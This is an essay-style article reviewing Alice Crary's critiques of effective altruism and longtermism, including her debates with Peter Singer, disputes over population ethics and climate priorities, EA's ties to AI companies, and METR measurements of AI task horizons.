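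That is why Crary thinks EA cannot absorb this critique by adding to the list of things it measures. But donors are rarely in the judge's position. Someone choosing between bed nets and a local theater isn't being asked to wrong anybody, and Crary allows comparisons of wellbeing when the situation calls for benevolence. Chappell defends EA on roughly this basis in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (*Public Affairs Quarterly*, 2023), describing its philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". People can keep their promises, look after their children and respect others' rights, and still try to do more good rather than less with the money and time they give away. Effective altruists who discussed Crary's talk online similarly said that most of them don't try to maximize anything when they are with their families.

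Crary's best response may be that giving is sometimes owed rather than benevolent. She thinks much of the wealth in rich countries rests on past and present injustice. If so, some donors may be more like debtors, and a debtor has to repay the person he owes even if someone else would benefit more. We would then need to decide what people are owed before asking which gift does the most good. This limits what effective altruism can claim, but it doesn't make funding bed nets a mistake, because if rich countries owe something to poor people in general, preventing malaria may be a good way to repay them.

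Crary also criticizes McMahan for claiming that EA is "independent of any theoretical commitments". McMahan's claim is more careful than that, since he is describing the arguments for giving made by Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger, which start from intuitions such as the one about the pond. Crary could reply that a person already needs a moral outlook to find the child's death terrible.

Some defenders of EA would accept that. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), published in the journal *Mind*, describes many effective altruists as taking "the view from everywhere". In the reviewer's experience, they feel about strangers roughly as others feel about friends, and they calculate because they cannot help everyone.

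The reviewer applies this to Singer, who paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease and later said it was probably not the best use of his money. Adams, in the 2023 volume, thinks he was right to pay but should not have disowned his reason for doing so. The reviewer estimates that five years of ordinary nursing care in Britain costs £200,000, an amount that effective altruists think could prevent the deaths of fifty children. Singer may have been entitled to spend the money, but his doubts are understandable.

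The dispute is therefore about whether we can compare outcomes without first taking up a moral outlook. Crary seems right that we can't. Even deciding how much a year with severe arthritis is worth requires judging what pain and stiffness take away from a life. But a person who cares about everyone alike also has a moral outlook, and can compare outcomes from within it. Crary could then no longer dismiss the comparisons as confused, and would have to argue that this outlook is worse than hers.

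### The composite critique

Crary considers the composite critique, which combines the other two, the most important. Crary argues that if values are part of social life, a detached method will misdescribe injustice and so cannot judge efforts to end it. In Crary's view, effective altruists prefer simple welfare programs because their picture of morality looks plausible only there, so their neglect of social movements is not an oversight.

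She finds support in feminist and anti-racist writers who say that elite perspectives often pass for neutral ones. As in her earlier example of office harassment, an observer has to appreciate what people suffer to describe their situation accurately. Crary concludes that EA cannot make room for these writers just by recruiting a more diverse staff, because the writers' views conflict with EA's principles.

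Chappell replies that if the evidence as a whole suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than the alternatives, effective altruists should support it by their own principles. If it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. Chappell points out that the evidence need not come from trials. Someone who thinks the civil rights movement greatly improved American society can use that history as a reason to support similar activism now.

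This is a good reply to the contributors who say EA is ineffective. It is less conclusive against Crary, who doubts that "a better bet" means anything until we have said what we are trying to achieve and for whom. Still, she calls EA's influence on animal advocacy damaging, and says that only people who understand the economics of factory farming can be "more than accidentally effective". She can say this within her own outlook, but she then needs some evidence that the groups she favors do better.

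The *Mind* reviewer gives effective altruists a different reason to listen to radicals. To calculate expected value, effective altruists must first list the ways the world might go, and people in a movement with one outlook will tend to imagine the same few. Radicals have thought harder about how a society could be organized differently, and some have built small communes that provide a little evidence. The reviewer adds that longtermists already accept large bets with tiny chances of success, so they can't reject revolution just because it is unlikely to succeed. But the reviewer doesn't accept that belonging to a community reduces the need for other evidence, since even people harmed by a social system may not know how it works.

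Crary accuses EA of moral corruption, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who uses it for ways of thinking that keep even sincere people from seeing a problem properly. EA encourages some followers to "earn to give", taking well-paid jobs in order to donate more, and Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in human history". Crary thinks a movement that relies on such fortunes is unlikely to ask how they were made, or whether the same economy produces the poverty and factory farms that EA tries to address. This would explain why EA appeals to the rich, but it doesn't show that their money does harm.

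Reviewers of the volume were divided. Oxford Public Philosophy's *A Review of ‘The Good it Promises, The Harm it Does’* welcomed it as a substantial critique. Chappell reviewed it with open contempt, complaining that nobody in it weighs the harm to activists against the gains to the people and animals that charities serve. His review also appeared in French in the magazine *L'Amorce*. Daniel Weltman's review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* is more sympathetic to the objections, but finds that most chapters barely engage with effective altruists' writing. Weltman adds that the book never discusses effective altruists' work for people alive today, which is a serious gap because the evidence for EA is strongest there.

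### The 2024 debate with Singer

Crary and Singer had already argued about disability and animals when they met again on July 10, 2024, for the American series Open to Debate. Crary began by saying that effective altruism should be abandoned, but she distinguished the movement from Singer, whom she respects. In her opening statement, which she posted as *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), she said that effective altruists oversimplify people's lives, neglect justice movements, support the status quo and, through longtermism, have lost their focus on poverty and animals.

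They spent much of the debate on evidence. In Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, Singer describes how researchers can give bed nets to a randomly chosen half of a group of villages, then compare deaths from malaria. If people use the nets for fishing, researchers can count that too. Singer contrasts this with the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to draw water while children played on it. Nobody had checked how long the children would keep playing. They got bored, and the women who fetched the water had to push it themselves.

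Crary replied that she did not object to trials, but that a program can succeed in a trial and fail elsewhere. Aid workers, she said, knew this long before GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose founders admit they started with no experience in philanthropy. Singer answered that experienced researchers run the trials in real villages and that GiveWell only gathers the results. That is fair, but a donor still can't tell from this whether bed nets that worked in one country will work in another.

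On animals, Crary said that companies often broke their promises to stop using cages. Singer recalled a study that put compliance above 90%, but didn't name it. When Crary mentioned groups in the Global South that try to change farming as a whole, Singer admitted that he didn't know much about them, but said they sounded like a great idea and that effective altruists would support them if they had some prospect of success. His unfamiliarity with these groups lent weight to the activists' complaint that EA overlooks them.

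Chappell, one of the invited questioners, asked Singer and Crary what moral risk each ran by taking their side. Singer cited the economist Angus Deaton's worry that aid lets governments neglect their own people. Crary said she couldn't answer the question as asked because it assumed a notion of effectiveness she rejects. Chappell had written the year before that EA's opponents "have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children" by putting donors off. He offered no evidence that anyone had stopped giving because of these opponents, but the risk is real, and Crary could have addressed it without accepting his idea of effectiveness.

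By the end, Crary was asking for "a bigger tent", with room for grassroots movements. Singer welcomed this and said EA should be open to ways of overcoming structural injustice, provided someone could show how they might work. Crary answered that a tent that big "is not Effective Altruism anymore", because the founders had claimed a distinctive and superior method. Singer thinks the founders did contribute something new, since no organization before GiveWell had rated charities by their impact.

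Most of what Crary said that evening was part of the institutional critique, which may be why Singer could agree with so much of it. Her deeper disagreement shows in her example of women campaigning against laws that take away their family's property when they are divorced or widowed. Singer could support the campaign if it had a good enough chance of making the women better off, whereas Crary would want the law changed because it robs them, even if those who win their case end up with little more to live on.

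## From effective altruism to longtermism and AI

Crary first wrote about longtermism with Adams and Gruen, in the coda to their 2023 volume, and then published her own attack in *Radical Philosophy* that April. She had been criticizing longtermism in print for more than a year when she debated Singer in 2024, and it has since become a main subject of her public lectures.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism (EA). Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosophers who founded EA, each wrote a longtermist book, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They think humanity may soon destroy itself, but could flourish for millions of years or more if it survives. They therefore give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's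 long-term potential. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI with the wrong values, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from climate change.

In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX, one of longtermism's biggest funders, went bankrupt. A jury later convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had known MacAskill since 2012, when MacAskill advised him to earn to give. Journalists began to say that longtermists flattered rich donors without asking how they had made their money. Crary agrees, but calls this criticism "desperately incomplete". She thinks longtermism would do harm even if all its donors obeyed the law, because it plays down present suffering and takes for granted the economy that made them rich.

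### Do extra happy people make the world better?

The case for putting the prevention of extinction first depends on very large numbers of possible future people. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), a hostile account, gives an example. Suppose we can help either a billion people living in extreme poverty today or one in every ten trillion of the 10²³ people who might live in the far future. The second group contains ten billion people, so someone who only counts the people helped should choose it.

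This kind of sum works for extinction only if it is a loss when possible people never exist. Many of us doubt that, because we think it matters how well people's lives go, not how many people there are. Philosophers call this view the intuition of neutrality. Longtermists usually reject it and hold that each extra person with a good enough life makes the world better.

MacAskill uses an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a woman who conceives now will have a child with migraines, but if she waits a few months she will have a different child without them. If adding a person is neutral, having either child is exactly as good as having none, so having the first is as good as having the second. But waiting is clearly better, so neutrality must be wrong.

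Crary refuses to take either side on whether more happy people would be a moral gain. She thinks we should "dissolve not solve" such puzzles, because there is no coherent abstract question to answer. Her approach recalls the resolute reading of "Caesar is a prime number", on which the sentence only seems to express a thought.

This handles the migraine case well. A woman who waits wants her future child to be healthy. That is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't involve comparing having a child with having none. The contradiction arises only if we place all three outcomes on one scale, a step Crary rejects.

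Extinction is a harder case for Crary. Derek Parfit, whose work in 1984 founded the field of population ethics, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. People can agree that the end of humanity would be a special kind of loss without counting possible people. Ord gives several reasons for preventing it, including what we owe to earlier generations, who built what we have and hoped we would pass it on. If Crary is right about neutrality, longtermists can no longer rely on the calculation that makes extinction outweigh nearly everything else, but they still have good reasons to try to prevent it.

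They also keep the part of their program about how well future people will live. MacAskill spends much of his book on the danger of bad values becoming permanent, for example under a world dictatorship. We can want to avoid that without wanting more people to exist.

Singer would keep a concern for the future but give less weight to extinction. He argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future, and is worth doing anyway. Crary rejects this too, because of her composite critique. She argues that if a detached method cannot recognize injustice now, it will not guide us well in acting for future people.

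### Climate change

Crary finds the worst effects of longtermism in Ord and MacAskill's writing on climate change. Ord says 13 degrees of warming would be a calamity "of an unprecedented scale", but not an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees. Crary finds it disturbing to make survival the main question when warming is already killing people and driving others from their homes. She adds that the harm falls mostly on Indigenous and racialized groups, who are vulnerable because of past injustice.

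She also objects to the remedies Ord and MacAskill recommend, which are clean energy, research on geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions. All of these would leave the economic system much as it is. Late in his book MacAskill says that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but he then advises readers to donate to effective nonprofits. Crary calls his talk of systemic change "empty rhetoric".

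In her best objection, Crary accepts the longtermists' concern with extinction. Ord thinks environmental breakdown is more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, by making politics less stable, than to cause it directly. Crary sees no reason that this makes it less urgent. Ord partly agrees, since he calls such dangers "risk factors" and thinks some matter more than most direct risks. A reader who looks only at his one-in-a-thousand estimate could miss this.

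Longtermists can reply that they are asking where extra money would help most. Ord points out that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. Climate policy receives vastly more. Someone can therefore give to pandemic prevention without believing that victims of warming matter less. MacAskill also treats clean energy investment as a model of what longtermists should support. These replies explain their priorities fairly well but do not answer Crary's complaint that Ord and MacAskill hardly consider changing the economy.

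### What longtermists would not do for the future

Crary says that, by longtermist reasoning, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to "justify almost any means". She admits that many longtermists oppose violence, but thinks they offer too few safeguards against their own calculations.

Longtermists do set some limits on doing harm for the sake of the future. MacAskill writes that calculations which seem to justify harming people are almost never right in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome. Ord warns readers against acting alone or without integrity, however much is at stake. "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, distinguishes which option has the best consequences from what we ought to do. Its claim about what we ought to do covers decisions such as where to donate or which career to choose,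 when the option that is best for the far future breaks no serious moral rule. On this view, a donor may fund pandemic research instead of bed nets, but may not steal to pay for the research.

Critics often quote the advice in an early version of that paper to set aside the first 100 or even 1,000 years of an action's effects "in the first instance". Read with the distinction in mind, this advice is about comparing outcomes and does not mean that we may do whatever we like to people alive today.

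These limits are more substantial than Crary suggests, but they leave two problems. Many people who believe in moral rules think we may break them when enough is at stake, and longtermists believe that more is at stake than anyone had realized. A rule against doing harm also does little for people whom nobody chooses to help. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for the long-term future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more productive and innovative. He later added a note that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary objects that he did not give up the reasoning behind his original claim.

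Crary takes her warning about mass sacrifice from Émile Torres, whom an MIT talk announcement described as a former effective altruist who now campaigns against these ideas. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the term TESCREAL for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that repugnant thought experiments are common in analytic ethics, and suggests that Torres may really be objecting to that whole way of doing philosophy. Crary might accept that description of her own view, because she has argued against detached moral theory since 2007. But the reply makes it harder to treat a philosopher's thought experiments as evidence of what longtermists would do in power.

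### Which came first?

On October 17 and 18, 2024, Crary and Torres hosted a symposium on resisting "the rush to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people at all or most intellectual tasks). The program of the New School for Social Research's *How (Not) to Build a Bunker* (2024) includes a talk by media theorist Douglas Rushkoff on how technology billionaires think, and a conversation in which Torres told Crary about joining and leaving the movement. Crary also discussed *The Nutmeg's Curse*, a book about colonialism and the climate crisis, with its author, novelist Amitav Ghosh.

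Another speaker discussed transhumanism, the view that we should use technology to overcome aging, disease and the limits of human intelligence. He spoke with the doctoral student Mollie Gleiberman, who had already called EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism: Doing Transhumanism Better* (2023).

Crary has changed her account of where longtermism came from. In 2023 she traced it to EA. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, a speech to the Oxford Union on March 5, 2026, she traced it to the Silicon Valley transhumanism of the 1990s. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk in Delft on April 17, 2026, she went further, saying "Longtermism comes before not after EA."

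Much of the story she tells in Delft is documented. As a graduate student, the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined an email list of transhumanists called Extropians, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. A year later he argued that because colonizing space would allow so many more people to live good lives, reducing threats to that future should be our top moral priority. By 2006 Ord was working with him, and they published a paper defending the enhancement of human intelligence.

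Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had also been on the Extropian list. In 2007 he wrote about being an "effective altruist" on a blog about better reasoning, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. That year, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. MacAskill did not start using the word "longtermism" until 2017.

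The central idea of longtermism is therefore older than effective altruism, and Crary is right to correct histories that leave this out. Her account of how one led to the other has less support. She writes that Ord "would have been aware" of the rationalists' route to effective altruism and of their hope of controlling AI, and that EA was good at raising money because of its ties with AI circles. Ord was on the blog, so he could have learned these things there, but this does not show that they led him to found a charity for the global poor. He could also have learned to care about extinction from Parfit, who supervised his doctorate.

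GiveWell's founders came to EA by a different route, having worked at a hedge fund. In 2012 one of them, Holden Karnofsky, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the New Republic's review of MacAskill's book, is more cautious than Crary's Delft talk, saying that EA and longtermism always shared "philosophical DNA".

Whether the work on poverty came before longtermism matters for what effective altruists might do next. If longtermism grew out of a movement for the poor, they could drop it and return to bed nets, as Singer would like. If Gleiberman is right, the work on poverty helped to make transhumanism respectable. Crary does not go that far, and says that early EA "wasn't AI-oriented". She also does not need the history to show that longtermists are wrong, since an idea that began on an eccentric email list could still be true.

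### Longtermism as cover for AI companies

Crary's recent lectures focus less on charity than on the companies trying to build AGI. In a Dublin lecture on October 2, 2025, summarized in UCD's *If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention* (2025), she accused longtermists of complicity in the harms of AI because they repeat the companies' claim that AGI is close and call building it the most important, and perhaps the most dangerous, thing humanity can do. Her *Publications* page lists an article based on a Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI", as published in the journal *Philosophy* in early 2026. According to the subtitle of her April essay for Public Seminar, money has given "immensely damaging ideas a foothold with philosophers and the public".

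Crary argues that longtermism lets companies present their business as a gift to humanity. If AGI could bring about a future with trillions of happy people, the harms of building it look small. She has in mind biased algorithms, the use of other people's work without permission, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, and data centers' demand for energy and water. In Delft she quoted Elon Musk's remark that his businesses "are philanthropy". She also described how people who made fortunes in technology fund longtermist research. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped start the Future of Life Institute and a center on existential risk at Cambridge. By her account, the institute received $650 million from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

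Some longtermists have helped to build the AI industry. Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. But others want to stop it. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems in 2023, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the research, by bombing data centers if necessary. Crary counts Yudkowsky as an extreme "doomer" and says that longtermism serves both doomers and enthusiasts, because both treat AGI as humanity's greatest undertaking. Warnings about a technology's power can help to sell it, but a demand to close the companies down is unlikely to protect them.

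Some people who fear extinction now share part of Crary's suspicion. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks EA's ties to the industry are too strong, and that it is too willing to let AI inherit the future. Both criticize EA for not protecting humanity well enough, whereas Crary thinks the worry about extinction is part of the problem.

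### Can language models become agents?

In Delft, Crary also questioned whether the companies are on the way to AGI. She said that language models seem to mean what they say because they are sensitive to how often expressions occur in their data. She allowed that they may become more accurate, but doubted that they will improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. She said this would take agency, which involves being able to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She saw no clear reason to expect agency from language models, and called the hope that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

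This is a demanding idea of agency, close to one the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended. A dog that digs under a fence is pursuing a goal, whether or not it asks itself if it should.

On November 20, 2026, seven months after the talk, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which includes new measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, METR had put the best horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the new report, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR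 put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

METR measured agency in the engineer's sense of the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without help. To finish a day's work, a model has to notice when something has failed and try another approach. This resembles one part of what Crary describes, since the model revises what it had been relying on, but it does not show that a model can ask whether the task is worth doing or care about the answer.

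Crary can therefore keep her definition, but it doesn't support her conclusion about self-improvement. A system that helps to build better AI must write code, run experiments and learn from the results. METR's tasks test such skills directly, and models are getting better at them quickly. Bostrom's fear doesn't depend on agency in Crary's sense either, because a machine that was very good at pursuing a goal would be more frightening if it could not ask whether it should pursue it.

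### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023), an AFP report, describes many critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as data theft and biased algorithms. Crary shares this complaint. She contrasts AI safety, which on her account deals only with a hypothetical rogue AGI, with AI ethics, which deals with present harms. She says doomers often try to block regulation that has nothing to do with safety. In support she quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that other researchers' concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. But Hinton was comparing dangers, and one can rank one danger above another without opposing laws against either.

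Of AI's present harms, Crary worries most about the damage to democracy. She says that generative AI encourages people to stop exercising their own skills and takes over decisions they would otherwise have to make together. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's program to modernize federal technology, which she says brought in systems that replaced experts and left officials with fewer decisions to make. As in *Inside Ethics*, she thinks we often need someone else's point of view to notice what is wrong. If machines spare us encounters with other points of view, we may lose chances to see that something should change. This would be a serious loss even if extinction were also a real danger.

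Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether worry about AI catastrophe displaces worry about AI's immediate harms in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

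This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or privacy. But a participant can say that everything worries her, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both preventing a rogue AGI and helping exploited workers. Legislators also have limited time, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study how they use it, or what years of such headlines might do. Crary's complaint is largely about funding and influence, so the experiments leave much of it untested. To support it, she would need to show that donors or governments did less about present harms because they were worried about extinction. Much of the longtermists' money might never have gone to those causes.
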